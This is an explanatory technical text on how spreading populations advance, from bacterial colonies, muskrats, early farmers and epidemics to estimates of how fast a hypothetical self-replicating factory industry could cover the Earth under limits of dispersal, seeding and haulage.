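No experiment has yet tested the model directly. Brezin and colleagues suggest growing colonies at different starting nutrient concentrations, both in narrow channels and on open dishes. Below the threshold, doubling the nutrient should double the distance a colony spreads in a given time in a channel, but increase it only about 1.4 times on a dish, and the colony's thickness shouldn't change. Above the threshold, thickness should rise in proportion to the nutrient. D_b is the only quantity in the model that is hard to measure independently. Brezin and colleagues also speculate that typical colonies lie close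 to the threshold, which would explain why similar experiments sometimes produce one kind of growth and sometimes the other.

The *E. coli* measurements count against the simplest form of the model. Brezin and colleagues note that microbial colonies advance at less than one of the model's speed units, which by the speed formula means D must be below 2.6. But D is proportional to the square of the nutrient concentration, so tripling the glucose should multiply D by nine, and the two values could not both lie between 1 and 2.6. Kannan and colleagues tripled the glucose, and their colonies advanced at similar, constant speeds.

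The mismatch probably arises because growth in the basic equations increases with nutrients without limit, whereas cells in the *E. coli* rim already had more glucose than they could use. The model may still be right about colonies where nutrients are scarcer, which it was meant to explain.

### Rim width and supply in an estimate

For a replicating industry, w is the distance behind the frontier within which factories still supply new sites. Suppose the industry doubles every year, so r is 0.693 per year. If only factories within 100 kilometres of the frontier supply new sites, the frontier advances 69 kilometres a year and takes about 290 years to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away. With a rim 1,000 kilometres wide, it takes about 29 years. If every factory can ship its output to the frontier, the rim is as wide as the industry, and growth stays exponential until vehicle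 speed limits it.

Anyone making an estimate therefore needs a reason for the rim width they assume. Busy factories in the interior don't prove that the rim is wide, since their output may all go into replacing worn-out machines or building more densely on old ground, much as a bacterial colony can grow upward.

The shape of the frontier can also distort a measurement of v. Himberg and Sengupta (2026), in *Geometry and dynamical morphology of growing bacterial colonies*, traced the outlines of *B. subtilis* colonies in time-lapse videos. Most stayed compact, but one strain became deeply lobed for about two days while its area kept growing smoothly. At its most irregular, its outline was about 1.4 times the circumference of a circle with the same area. Calculating the front speed at that point from the growth in area, assuming a circular colony, would have given a speed about 40% too high.

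The rim also needs a continuing supply of raw materials. A frontier that mines the ground it has just reached finds fresh ore as long as it keeps moving. But if the industry depends on something that seeps in from the surroundings, such as groundwater, it may drain the area ahead faster than it advances. The front would then slow down, and even assuming a constant speed would be too optimistic. The table compares two frontiers that both cover 100 kilometres in their first year.

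| Time since the start | Distance at constant speed | Distance if it grows as the square root of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 km | 100 km |
| 4 years | 400 km | 200 km |
| 25 years | 2,500 km | 500 km |
| 100 years | 10,000 km | 1,000 km |

The square-root law applies to supplies that arrive by diffusion, which takes four times as long to cover twice the distance. A truck takes only twice as long, so an industry supplied by road needn't slow down in this way, though it needs more trucks as the distance grows.

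## Calculate the speed of a front spread by random movement

A growing population can spread at a steady speed even when its members move in no preferred direction. Cells in an *E. coli* colony are pushed by their neighbours, muskrats walk, and early farming families walked in search of land, but on a large enough scale none of these movements has a preferred direction. The speed of the front depends on the growth rate r and on a diffusion constant D, which measures how widely individuals scatter. Anyone who can measure r and D can estimate this speed before the front has moved.

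### The Fisher-KPP equation

Ronald Fisher published the standard equation for such fronts in 1937, and so did Andrey Kolmogorov, Ivan Petrovsky and Nikolai Piskunov, whose initials supply the rest of its name:

∂n/∂t = D∇²n + rn(1 − n/K)

Here n is the number of individuals per square kilometre at a given place, and the left side is the rate at which n changes.

The term D∇²n stands for movement. The symbol ∇²n compares the density at a place with the density just around it. If the surroundings are more crowded, more individuals wander in than wander out, and the term is positive. D sets how quickly this happens and has units of area per time, such as square kilometres per year. (The colony model in the previous section used the same letter for a ratio without units.)

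The term rn(1 − n/K) represents growth, where K is the density at which the ground is full. While n is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and n grows exponentially at rate r. As n approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops.

### Deriving the front speed from the thin leading edge

Far out in front there are very few individuals, so n/K is negligible and growth is simply rn. Suppose that density falls off ahead of the frontier as e^(−sx), where x is distance and s is the steepness of the edge, and that this profile moves outward at speed v without changing shape. Then n is proportional to e^(−s(x − vt)). Putting this into the equation and cancelling the common factor gives sv = Ds² + r, or

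v = Ds + r/s

A gently sloping edge (small s) moves fast because of the second part. Individuals already live far ahead, and as they multiply, the frontier seems to sweep over them. With a steep edge, the first part is large, because movement carries many individuals down the slope, but the same movement soon flattens the edge. The speed is lowest when s = √(r/D). Both parts then equal √(rD), and

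v = 2√(rD)

A population that starts in one place will settle to this lowest speed, because there is no existing population ahead of it that thins out gradually with distance. *The velocity of spatial population expansion* (van den Bosch, Metz and Diekmann, 1990) compares this to a row of firepots, each close enough to light the next. If someone fits the pots with fuses of increasing length and lights all the fuses at once, fire appears to race along the row. But if that person lights only the pots at one end, the fire has to spread from pot to pot, and it moves at the lowest speed.

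*Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations* (Skellam, 1951) derives the same speed, using different symbols, without assuming a shape for the edge. If one individual's descendants multiply freely, there are e^(rt) of them after time t. Random movement leaves a fraction e^(−R²/4Dt) of them more than a distance R from the start. The expected number beyond R is the product of these two, which equals one when R = 2√(rD) × t. The outermost individual therefore moves outward at a speed of 2√(rD).

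This second calculation ignores crowding and still gives the right speed, because crowding slows growth only where the ground is filling up, behind the leading edge. The speed therefore depends on the growth rate at low density, which for most species is their highest. K does not appear in the formula, so the front moves no faster over ground that can hold twice as many individuals.

Density at the edge falls off over a distance of about √(D/r). *Inference for population dynamics in the Neolithic period* (2013) puts this width at about 30 kilometres for early farmers in Europe and, because that is small compared with a continent, treats the frontier as a line that moves at constant speed.

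### From displacements to a front speed

D comes from records of how far individuals move. If an animal wanders at random on a plane, the average of its squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time:

D = (mean squared displacement) / 4t

The 4 is there because random movement contributes 2Dt along each of two perpendicular directions. Leaving it out makes D four times too large and doubles the front speed, a mistake researchers made for years when studying the spread of farming.

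The muskrat, a North American rodent, provides a worked example. A Czech nobleman released five of them near Prague, and from 1905 their descendants spread across central Europe. Van den Bosch and colleagues took the displacement data from a later marking study because it was the only large one in Europe they knew of. Trappers recovered 109 marked females within a year. About three-quarters were within 2 kilometres of where they had been marked, but some had gone more than 10.

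1. **Displacement.** After adjusting for the animals' ages, van den Bosch and colleagues estimate that birthplaces of daughters scatter around the mother's birthplace with a standard deviation of 4.5 kilometres along each axis. The mean squared distance is therefore 2 × 4.5², or 40.5 square kilometres.
2. **Time.** Mothers give birth at an average age of 1.41 years, so D = 40.5 / (4 × 1.41) = 7.2 square kilometres per year.
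3. **Growth rate.** Each female leaves 3.1 daughters on average. The natural logarithm of 3.1 is 1.13, and dividing it by 1.41 years gives r = 0.80 per year, a doubling time of about ten months.
4. **Front speed.** v = 2√(0.80 × 7.2) = 4.8 kilometres per year.

Because the distances are squared, the few animals that travel far contribute most of the total. One muskrat that moves 20 kilometres adds as much as 400 that move one kilometre each. An estimate of D can therefore be much too low if the study misses a few of the long-distance travellers, or much too high if it records only them.

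### The muskrats' actual spread

Skellam used a map of the apparent boundary of the muskrats' range in various years up to 1930. The boundary was too irregular to have a single radius, so he measured the area inside it and took the square root. For a circle that expands at constant speed, this square root increases linearly with time, and Skellam's plot for the muskrats was also a straight line.

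If the area occupied by muskrats had grown exponentially at r = 0.80 per year, one square kilometre would have become about 490 million in 25 years, nearly the whole surface of the Earth, including the oceans. A circle whose radius grows by 11 kilometres a year, the muskrats' observed speed, covers about 240,000 square kilometres in that time.

The straight line is good evidence for a constant speed, but 11 kilometres a year is more than twice the 4.8 that the formula predicts. The formula would match the observed speed if r times D were about five times larger. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect their inputs, because the birth and survival figures date from after 1930, when muskrat populations may already have been crowded, and a single marking study may not represent all of Europe.

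Part of the gap also comes from the formula itself, which uses only the average squared distance and ignores how the distances are distributed. Most muskrats stay close to home while a few go far, and this spreads a population faster than the same average squared distance would if moves were more alike. A fuller model that allows for the shape of the dispersal kernel and the timing of births gives 7.0 kilometres a year. (If long jumps are frequent enough, the speed may never become constant at all.)

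Another group had used the simple formula for the same invasion and got speeds of 6 to 32 kilometres a year. Van den Bosch and colleagues object that the group's displacement data included males, which roam farther than females but can't found a population by themselves. Some of the data also left out pioneers that had settled nearby, and none of it included journey times. Anyone collecting distances for a machine population could make the same mistakes, for instance by including deliveries of spare parts in the average, although only complete new factories can start a new centre of growth.

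### Farming in Europe and the delay between generations

Farming spread into Europe from the Near East and took more than 3,000 years to reach the north-west. In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza plotted the radiocarbon dates of 53 early farming sites against distance from the presumed origin and found an average speed of about 1 kilometre a year. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) repeated the analysis with 735 sites and found a speed of 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year, with no overall tendency to speed up or slow down.

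Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the steady speed with the Fisher-KPP equation. But with growth of 3% a year and a mean squared displacement of 1,700 square kilometres per 25-year generation, their method predicts almost three times the observed speed. In *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, Fort and Méndez (1999) traced the excess to two causes, one of which was the missing factor of 4 in D.

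The other was a delay. In the Fisher-KPP equation everyone is always on the move, and a newborn starts to wander at once. Farmers' children stay with their parents until they grow up, and a family that has found land stays there for about a generation. Fort and Méndez therefore let each family move once every τ years and worked out how density changes over that interval. Their equation has extra terms, and its front speed is

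v = 2√(rD) / (1 + rτ/2)

With r at 0.03 per year and τ at 25 years, the denominator is 1.375, so the delay takes 27% off the speed.

| Calculation for early farmers | Front speed (km per year) |
|---|---|
| D without the factor of 4, no delay | 2.86 |
| D with the factor of 4, no delay | 1.43 |
| D with the factor of 4, delay of 25 years | 1.04 |
| Observed, from the 53 sites | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The growth rate is based on two human populations that settled empty land, and the displacements on Ethiopian shifting cultivators and Aboriginal Australians. Because none of these inputs comes from the archaeological dates, the agreement is more impressive than a fitted curve would be. However, it is a guess that early European farmers moved much as these peoples did.

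The agreement is also less exact than the table suggests. Pinhasi and colleagues put plausible ranges on every input, which gives 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year with the delayed formula. The same ranges without the delay give 0.9 to 1.6, which still overlaps the observed range. We know children stay with their parents, and that is a better reason to include the delay than the agreement with observation.

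The formula assumes that farmers themselves spread, but hunter-gatherers might have copied farming from their neighbours. The speed of the front can't show which happened, because realistic rates of learning barely changed it in simulations by LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025). Their paper, *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, also fits the model to ancestry, which is more informative, using ancient DNA from 618 people. The fit suggests that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer in any year, so farming spread mainly through the movement of farmers. In the simulation that best matched the observed speed, people moved about 5 kilometres a year along each axis. This corresponds to a D of 12.5 square kilometres per year, not far from the 17 that Fort and Méndez used.

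The spread slowed in the north, although its average speed was steady. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* maps 902 dates and attributes the slowdown to competition for space with the hunter-gatherers who already lived there. An industry that has to buy or clear occupied land would similarly have a lower r at its frontier than on empty ground, so the speed calculation should use the frontier value.

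For any replicator that stays in place between moves, the correction depends on the ratio of τ to the doubling time T. Since r = 0.693/T, the denominator is 1 + 0.35τ/T. A delay of a tenth of a doubling time reduces the speed by about 3%, and a delay of one doubling time reduces it by 26%. The formula shouldn't be used once τ exceeds about three doubling times, because beyond that it predicts that faster growth slows the frontier. *Reaction-diffusion waves of advance in the transition to agricultural economics* (Fort and Méndez, 1999) later extended the theory to include the higher-order terms that the first version leaves out.

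### When the formula fails

**No growth at low density.** The derivation assumes that a few scattered individuals multiply at the full rate r. Many species can't do this because isolated animals fail to find mates, which ecologists call an Allee effect. A lone factory that depends on parts from dozens of specialised neighbours would have a similar difficulty. In either case, the thin edge dies out, and the front advances only as fast as the denser region behind it can push it.

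The remedy is to replace the growth term with one that is negative below some threshold density. Let the threshold be a fraction α of the full density K, and let r now be the highest growth rate per head, which the usual version of this model places midway between the threshold and K. The front speed becomes

v = √(2rD) × (1 − 2α) / (1 − α)

With a threshold at 10% of full density, the front moves at 63% of the Fisher-KPP speed. With a threshold at 25%, it moves at 47% of that speed. At 50% it stands still, and above 50% it retreats. An industry could avoid most of this slowdown by sending out complete sets of factories that can support one another from the start.

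Some replicators spread only when their neighbours crowd them. Fisher-KPP predictions have held up well for organisms that move by themselves, such as bacteria swimming in very thin agar. But Brezin and colleagues note that in dense colonies of cells that cannot swim, the density drops abruptly to zero at the edge, with no thin fringe in front.

A common remedy is to make the diffusion constant proportional to density, so that it falls to zero on empty ground. If D is its value where the ground is full, the front speed is √(rD/2), about a third of what the original formula gives. This version also produces the abrupt edge. But the speed still rises as the square root of r, so this version doesn't fit the *E. coli* measurements unless movement also depends on growth.

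In the Fisher-KPP equation, a population that starts at one point has some density everywhere an instant later, which implies that a few individuals moved faster than is physically possible. This error is usually negligible. With the muskrats' D, the share of animals more than 100 kilometres away after a year is about 10⁻¹⁵¹. But the formula for the front's speed, 2√(rD), has no upper limit, so for a replicator that grows very fast, the result can exceed the speed of the vehicles that carry its offspring.

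Fort and Méndez's delayed equation removes the flaw because nothing in it can travel faster than √(2D/τ). For early farmers this limit is 1.17 kilometres a year, slightly above the front speed. An estimate for machines can more simply avoid the flaw by using the lower of 2√(rD) and the speed of the vehicles.

### Random movement compared with a growing rim

For bacterial colonies, front speed was v = rw, where the rim width w stayed about the same at different growth rates. A front spread by random movement has speed 2√(rD), and dividing this by r gives an effective rim width of 2√(D/r). This width shrinks as growth gets faster, because individuals have less time to wander before the ground around them fills.

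Suppose an industry cuts its doubling time from four years to one, which makes r four times larger. The frontier then moves twice as fast if D stays the same, or four times as fast if the width of the rim stays the same instead.

D may not stay the same when r rises, though. Muskrats can wander whether or not they are breeding, but a factory would probably move only once, when its parent ships it to a site. Suppose every factory makes one copy a year and places it 100 kilometres away in a random direction. Only the copy moves, so the mean squared displacement, averaged over parent and copy, is 5,000 square kilometres a year. D is then 1,250 square kilometres per year, and the front speed is 59 kilometres a year. If factories copy themselves twice as fast and ship each copy just as far, D doubles along with r because there are twice as many moves per year, so the speed doubles too. For replicators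 that move once per copy, speed is therefore proportional to r, provided r rises because the copying cycle gets shorter.

The growing-rim formula is the better choice for machines that place their offspring deliberately, because such an industry would send its copies to empty ground at the frontier. Random placement sends many of them back over ground that is already full. The two methods still give similar speeds, since the rim formula gave 69 kilometres a year for a 100-kilometre rim, close to the figure for random placement. A planner can also decide the rim width, or at least work it out from the range of the vehicles and the capacity of the roads.

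The random formula could still suit an industry in which thousands of owners choose sites for their own reasons. Skellam argued that animals reacting to a series of local irregularities move almost as if by chance, and scattered business decisions may add up similarly. He also warned that even a slight steady drift in one direction eventually matters more than all the random movement. In ten times the time, drift carries a population ten times as far, while random movement carries a typical individual only about three times as far. If owners have even a mild preference for unoccupied land, the random formula will underestimate how fast the frontier moves.

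## Allow for long jumps and many starting points

A few offspring that travel far can get ahead of any steady front. Suppose an industry doubles every year behind a frontier that advances 69 kilometres a year, and a ship carries one factory to a site 1,000 kilometres ahead. By the time the frontier reaches the site, more than 14 years later, the lone factory will have become about 22,000 factories with a frontier of their own, if it can supply itself. So even if almost all offspring settle nearby, whether the population keeps a steady front depends on how many travel far.

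### Thin and fat tails

The dispersal kernel is the probability that an offspring settles at a given distance from its parent. Long jumps depend on the kernel's tail, which describes the small share of offspring that go farthest. The tail is thin if it shrinks at least exponentially with distance, and fat if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose one new factory in 100 is built more than 100 kilometres from its parent. If that share falls exponentially with distance, one in 10,000 is built more than 200 kilometres away and one in 10²⁰ more than 1,000 kilometres away, so in practice none go that far. If the share instead falls with the inverse square of distance, one in 400 is built more than 200 kilometres away and one in 10,000 more than 1,000 kilometres away. An industry with a million factories would then have about a hundred that were built more than 1,000 kilometres from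 their parents.

Kot, Lewis and van den Driessche (1996), in *Dispersal Data and the Spread of Invading Organisms*, showed how strongly the kernel's tail can affect the spread. As kernels, they used five curves fitted to 1943 data on marked fruit flies that researchers had released and recaptured. They then simulated an invasion along a line, in which the flies multiplied up to tenfold each generation before scattering. Four of the kernels have thin tails and gave fronts that moved at constant speed. The fifth, which fitted the data best, has a fat tail, and its front kept accelerating, with distance growing as the square of time. By their formulas, this front is about 16 kilometres out after 12 generations, compared with less than one kilometre for the best-fitting normal distribution.

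The traps reached only 380 metres from the release point, so nearly all of this difference comes from flights longer than any in the data. Kot and colleagues warn against extrapolating this way. They also point out that every real organism has some maximum range, and that cutting off the tail there makes the speed constant again, though perhaps very high.

Some organisms travel far enough for rare long jumps to affect how fast they spread. Wheat stem rust, a fungus whose spores drift on the wind, moved north across the United States at about 54 kilometres a day in 1923. In 1925 it appeared almost simultaneously across 970 kilometres, possibly after a single shower of spores.

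### Growth laws for power-law jumps

The equations Kot and colleagues used treat the population as a continuous density, so a millionth of a fly can land far away and start to multiply at once. For a kernel that falls as a power of distance, these equations predict that the radius grows exponentially. Hallatschek and Fisher (2014) explain in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal* that this prediction is wrong because it depends on distant populations that start from an expected number of arrivals far below one. In most cases, no individual has arrived there.

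Hallatschek and Fisher modeled whole individuals instead. They studied a beneficial mutation spreading through a population, but their results apply to any replicator that jumps onto empty ground and fills it. They assumed that in d dimensions, the chance of an offspring landing at a particular spot a distance r away falls as 1/r^(d+μ). On a plane this is 1/r^(2+μ), and the share of offspring that travel at least a distance r falls as 1/r^μ, so long jumps are more common when μ is small.

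Their argument relates the size of the occupied region at time T to its size at half that time. Let ℓ(t) be the region's radius at time t, and consider a spot at distance ℓ(T) from the start:

1. For the spot to fill by time T, an offspring must have landed near it earlier and founded a colony that then grew over it.
2. The likeliest time for that jump is about T/2. Much earlier, the parent region was too small to send many offspring. Much later, the new colony would have too little time to grow, so the offspring would have to land very close to the spot.
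3. At T/2 the parent region had radius ℓ(T/2), and by time T the new colony has grown to the same radius. The number of possible starting points is proportional to ℓ(T/2)², and so is the number of useful landing points.
4. Multiplying these by the time available and the chance of so long a jump gives the expected number of successful jumps. The region's edge lies where that number is about one:

ε T ℓ(T/2)⁴ / ℓ(T)^(2+μ) ≈ 1

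Here ε measures how frequent long jumps are. If the radius grows as t^β, the powers of T cancel only when 1 + 4β = (2 + μ)β, so β = 1/(μ − 2). At μ = 3 this gives β = 1, a constant speed. For larger μ, jumps as long as the region's radius are too rare to speed up the front, which keeps a constant speed. At μ = 2 or below, no power of time satisfies the equation, and growth is faster than any power.

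| Of the offspring that travel at least r, the share that travel at least 2r | μ | Radius on a plane after a long time t | Effect of doubling the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/8 | Above 3 | Proportional to t | Radius doubles |
| Between 1/8 and 1/4 | 2 to 3 | Proportional to t^(1/(μ − 2)) | At μ = 2.5, radius quadruples |
| 1/4 | 2 | About e^((ln t)² / (8 ln 2)) | Radius multiplies by about t^(1/4) |
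| More than 1/4 | 0 to 2 | About e^(Bt^η), with η = log₂(4/(2 + μ)) | At μ = 1, the logarithm of the radius grows by a third |

The last row is a stretched exponential, in which B is a constant and η lies between 0 and 1. At μ = 1, η is 0.42. As μ approaches zero, η approaches 1 and growth becomes exponential, because offspring are then almost equally likely to land anywhere. In simulations on a line of up to a billion sites, growth followed the predicted curves closely.

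When μ is between 2 and 3, the average squared distance is finite, so an estimator can calculate D and get a plausible front speed from 2√(rD), but the real front accelerates. In this range, faster local growth makes the acceleration start sooner but hardly changes the later spread, which depends on how often long jumps occur.

The formulas can also take a very long time to become accurate. At μ = 1.8, Hallatschek and Fisher calculate that the stretched exponential appears only after more than a million times the period in which long jumps first become important. A population would have covered the Earth long before then. The table helps identify the type of growth, but forecasting distances in kilometres requires applying the half-time argument step by step.

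This assumes that the interior keeps sending offspring out. In an epidemic where patients soon recover, only people near the edge can start distant outbreaks, and the front then moves at constant speed for any μ above 2. The lunar plan in which each factory builds three others and then stops would be limited in the same way.

### Plague over land and influenza by air

Human diseases show how similar replicators spread under two transport systems. The Black Death reached Europe's Mediterranean coast in 1347, Germany in 1349, and Scandinavia and Russia in 1350. Marvel, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *The small-world effect is a modern phenomenon*, estimated that it spread at about 800 kilometres a year, or 2 kilometres a day, and that this speed stayed roughly constant for over three years. A rider could cover 160 kilometres in the four days a victim stayed infectious, so travel speed did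 not limit the plague's spread.

In 1974, J. V. Noble applied a diffusive model to the plague. *Spatial Networks* (2010) estimates D at roughly 10,000 square kilometres a year for such a model, based on an assumed speed for the spread of news. With that value, 2√(rD) equals 800 kilometres a year if infections double about every 16 days. This is a weak check because D is little better than a guess.

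Marvel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the steady front. They prove that, in their model, a wave can keep a constant speed only if contact between people falls off at least exponentially with distance. But their model also treats infection as a continuous density. Hallatschek and Fisher's results show that when individuals are counted separately, the front can be steady even if jump distances have a power-law tail, as long as μ is above 3. The plague's steady advance is therefore good evidence that infected people rarely made long journeys, but it doesn't show that the frequency of journeys fell exponentially with distance.

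Later work suggests the plague front was less smooth than it first appeared. *Trade routes and plague transmission in pre-industrial Europe* finds that plague repeatedly entered through a few trading ports and then moved inland. Yue, Lee and Wu (2016), in *Navigable rivers facilitated the spread and recurrence of plague in pre-industrial Europe*, examined 5,559 outbreaks between 1347 and 1760, and 95.5% of them were within 10 kilometres of a navigable river. This is probably partly because towns tend to stand on rivers, but wider rivers also had more outbreaks. The steady front on a map of Europe seems to be an average over many boat trips and port landings, and most of the trips were short compared with the continent.

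With air travel, a disease no longer spreads across the map as a front. *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) describes a simulated pandemic that starts in Hong Kong and spreads through 4,069 airports. Distance in kilometres explained only 34% of the variation in arrival times. A straight line fitted to the arrivals gives an average speed of 331 kilometres a day, about 150 times the plague's, but it predicts the date for any one city badly. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, distance from Mexico explained 4% of the variation in arrival times among 140 countries.

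Brockmann and Helbing replaced kilometres with an effective distance based on traffic. If a fraction P of the passengers who leave one airport fly to another, the effective distance between the two is

1 − ln P

A flight that takes a tenth of the departing passengers has a length of 3.3, and one that takes a hundredth has a length of 5.6. The effective distance between two cities is the total length of the flights on the shortest route. Two flights that each take half of the departing passengers add up to 3.4, so a city reached through a busy hub can be closer than one reached by a direct flight that few passengers take.

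In the simulation, effective distance explained 97% of the variation in arrival times. Some of that agreement comes from using the same traffic data to simulate the epidemic and to measure the distances. The real epidemics are a fairer test. In both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2003 SARS epidemic, arrival times rose roughly linearly with effective distance. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) generalises the measure to count all the routes an infection could take.

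The method also works to some extent for freight. In 2011, contaminated sprouts from a farm in northern Germany caused about 4,000 *E. coli* infections around the country. Brockmann and Helbing modelled food shipments between 412 districts and looked for the district around which the cases formed the most even ring in effective distance. In three of the four weeks they tested, this was the farm's district, although a few others scored almost as well.

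If a self-replicating industry ships new factories through ports, the order in which regions receive their first factory should depend more on the volume of traffic than on distance. A speed in kilometres per year measured along one busy route will therefore not apply elsewhere.

### Dividing the Earth among many seeds

Seeding means sending offspring far ahead of the frontier to start new centres of growth. Animals and viruses do this by chance, but an industry can choose where its seeds go. If it places K seeds evenly, each has to cover only 1/K of the area, and the distance each frontier must travel shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

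The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so each of 1,000 seeds has to cover 510,000 square kilometres, the area of a disc with a radius of about 400 kilometres. The table uses the frontier from the earlier example, with a doubling time of one year and a rim 100 kilometres wide. It ignores the difference between land and sea.

| Evenly spaced seeds | Distance each frontier must cover | Time at 69 km per year |
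|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km | 290 years |
| 10 | 4,100 km | 59 years |
| 100 | 1,280 km | 18 years |
| 1,000 | 400 km | 6 years |

The last column leaves out the years in which each colony is still small, and the time needed to build the seeds. Suppose the industry starts as one factory that occupies a square kilometre, and doubles every year. After ten years it has about 1,000 factories, which it scatters over the globe. Each grows into a colony that keeps doubling every year for 15 years, until its radius is 100 kilometres, the width of the rim. The colony then takes 6 more years to reach 400 kilometres. The total is 31 years, plus the time the seeds spend in transit. Unlimited doubling would take 29 years, and a single colony would need just over 300.

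### How long seeding keeps growth exponential

Since each colony grows exponentially until its radius reaches the rim width w, K colonies together can do so until they cover K × πw². Doubling the number of seeds therefore adds one doubling time to the exponential phase. In the example, this phase lasts 15 years with one colony and 25 years with 1,000, by which time the colonies cover about 6% of the Earth. To keep growth exponential until the whole surface is full, the industry needs

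K = (2a/w)²

seeds, where a is the Earth's radius. For a rim of 100 kilometres this is about 16,000. A rim of 1,000 kilometres requires only about 160.

Seeding early greatly reduces the transport needed. If the industry stays in one place for its first 15 years and then sends out 1,000 single factories, it covers the Earth in 36 years, compared with 31 if it seeds early. To still finish in 31 years, it would have to divide everything it has built among the sites, which means shipping about 31,000 factories instead of 1,000.

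### What limits seeding

**The smallest viable seed.** A seed must be large enough to grow by itself. *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (2015) notes that a strong Allee effect stops long jumps from accelerating an invasion, because individuals that travel too far die without founding a colony. Kot and colleagues calculated the minimum size of a founding group for a population that shrinks wherever it is below 20% of full density. With one of their thin-tailed fruit-fly kernels, the group must occupy a strip at least 18 metres wide, about half the average distance a fly travels. A narrower group dies out because too many of its offspring land outside the strip.

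An industry's smallest viable seed is the smallest set of mines, power plants and factories that can make all of its own parts. Freitas and Gilbreath assumed a seed of 100 tons for the Moon, and 1,000 such seeds would weigh only 100,000 tons. But a real seed might be far larger. In the example, exponential growth ends when the industry covers 31,000 square kilometres. If each seed had to cover 1,000 square kilometres, an industry of that size could split into only 31 seeds.

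Five years after starting work, each of those 31 seeds has grown back to 31,000 square kilometres and can split again, which gives nearly 1,000 colonies after the second round. A large minimum size therefore need not end exponential growth, but each round requires moving nearly the whole industry.

A new seed colony needs fuel, spare parts and perhaps refined metals until its own mines and plants are working. If getting them working takes two years, every round of seeding adds two years to the schedule.

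Permanent imports are a bigger problem, because they grow with the colony. Suppose 5% of every new factory, by mass, has to come from the parent industry. A colony that grows from one factory to 31,000 then needs imports equal in mass to about 1,600 complete factories. The first shipment was one factory, so counting only the seeds would understate the transport more than a thousandfold. The colony also can't double faster than its supplier increases deliveries.

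Once the colonies produce more than their rims can absorb, growth is surface-limited again. Even if 1,000 seeds are perfectly spaced, the last corners between neighbouring discs are about 440 kilometres from the nearest seed, and spreading that far adds about half a year.

Poor spacing causes a longer delay. If the industry drops 1,000 seeds at random, some land close together and others leave wide gaps. Evenly spaced colonies would cover nearly the whole surface once each had a radius of 400 kilometres, but randomly placed colonies of that size still leave about 37% of it empty. To leave only 1% empty, they have to grow to a radius of about 860 kilometres, which takes almost 7 more years. The industry can shorten this delay by sending new seeds into the largest gaps, provided factories in the crowded interior can still get their products out.

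## Check haulage capacity and transit delay

A colony that imports 5% of its parts needs a cargo fleet that grows with it. Vehicle speed by itself won't slow an industry that doubles every year, because a cargo ship travels faster than the industry's frontier until the Earth is nearly full. But the industry may still have too few vehicles, roads or ports, and materials in transit produce nothing. A shortage of haulage capacity can end exponential growth at any doubling time. Transit delay leaves growth exponential but lengthens the doubling time, slightly for a slow industry and greatly for a fast one.

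### Supply through a single hub

Suppose N identical factories are spread evenly over a disc, and everything they use arrives at a port in the middle. The average distance from the port to a factory is two-thirds of the disc's radius. At the same density, four times as many factories need a disc with twice the radius, so the average distance grows as √N. Each factory still needs the same tonnage, so total haulage (tonnage times distance) grows as N × √N, or N^(3/2).

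Jayanth Banavar, Amos Maritan and Andrea Rinaldo proved a general version of this in 1999. When a network feeds N evenly spread sites from one source, the amount of material in transit has to grow at least as fast as N^(3/2) on a plane and N^(4/3) in a volume. They used the second result to explain why large animals use less energy per kilogram than small ones.

The mean haul grows in proportion to the radius even if the supplies don't all come from one port. If every factory buys from partners scattered at random over the disc, the mean haul is about 0.9 times the radius.

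The industry has to build its own trucks and roads, and these take up capital that could have gone into factories. Count one factory as one unit of capital, and let N* be the number of factories at which transport equipment adds up to as much capital as the factories themselves. If transport capital is proportional to haulage, each factory needs √(N/N*) units of it on average, and the industry's total capital is

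N(1 + √(N/N*))

Only the factories produce anything. If they invest at rate r₀ per factory, total investment is r₀N, and r₀ is the growth rate the industry would have if haulage cost nothing. New factories stand at the edge of the disc, 1.5 times as far from the port as the average one, so adding a factory costs 1 + 1.5√(N/N*). Dividing investment by this cost gives the number of factories added per unit of time:

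dN/dt = r₀N / (1 + 1.5√(N/N*))

While N is much smaller than N*, the denominator is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Once N is much larger than N*, the 1 no longer matters and the right-hand side becomes (2/3)r₀√(N*N). The solution is then approximately

N = N*(r₀t/3)²

Growth has become quadratic, even though there is no limit on the frontier's speed and offspring can settle anywhere. The disc's radius is proportional to √N, so it increases at a constant speed of r₀R*/3, where R* is the radius of a disc that holds N* factories. On a map, this would look the same as growth confined to a rim of width R*/3.

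For example, if an industry would double every year with free haulage, and its transport capital equals its factory capital when the mean haul is 1,000 kilometres, then R* is 1,500 kilometres.

| Radius of the industry | Mean haul | Transport's share of all capital | Doubling time at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 100 km | 9% | 1.15 years |
| 470 km | 320 km | 24% | 1.5 years |
| 1,500 km | 1,000 km | 50% | 2.5 years |
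| 4,700 km | 3,200 km | 76% | 5.7 years |

The number of factories increases a thousandfold between the first row and the last, which takes 23 years, compared with 10 if haulage were free. The frontier's speed approaches 350 kilometres a year, and one of the industry's trucks could drive that far in a day.

The weakest assumption here is that transport capital is proportional to haulage. A road that carries ten trucks a day takes nearly as much capital to build as one that carries a thousand, so a young industry probably needs more transport capital than the formula gives. A large one may need less, because big ships and busy railways require less capital per tonne moved.

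### Local supply keeps growth exponential

The slowdown disappears if hauls stop getting longer. Suppose the industry opens new mines and ports as it spreads, so each one serves an area of fixed size. The mean haul then stays the same as the number of factories grows, and transport capital is a fixed fraction c of factory capital. Total capital is N(1 + c), and the industry grows exponentially at a rate r₀/(1 + c). With a mean haul of 100 kilometres in the example above, c is 0.1 and the doubling time is 1.1 years, however large the industry gets.

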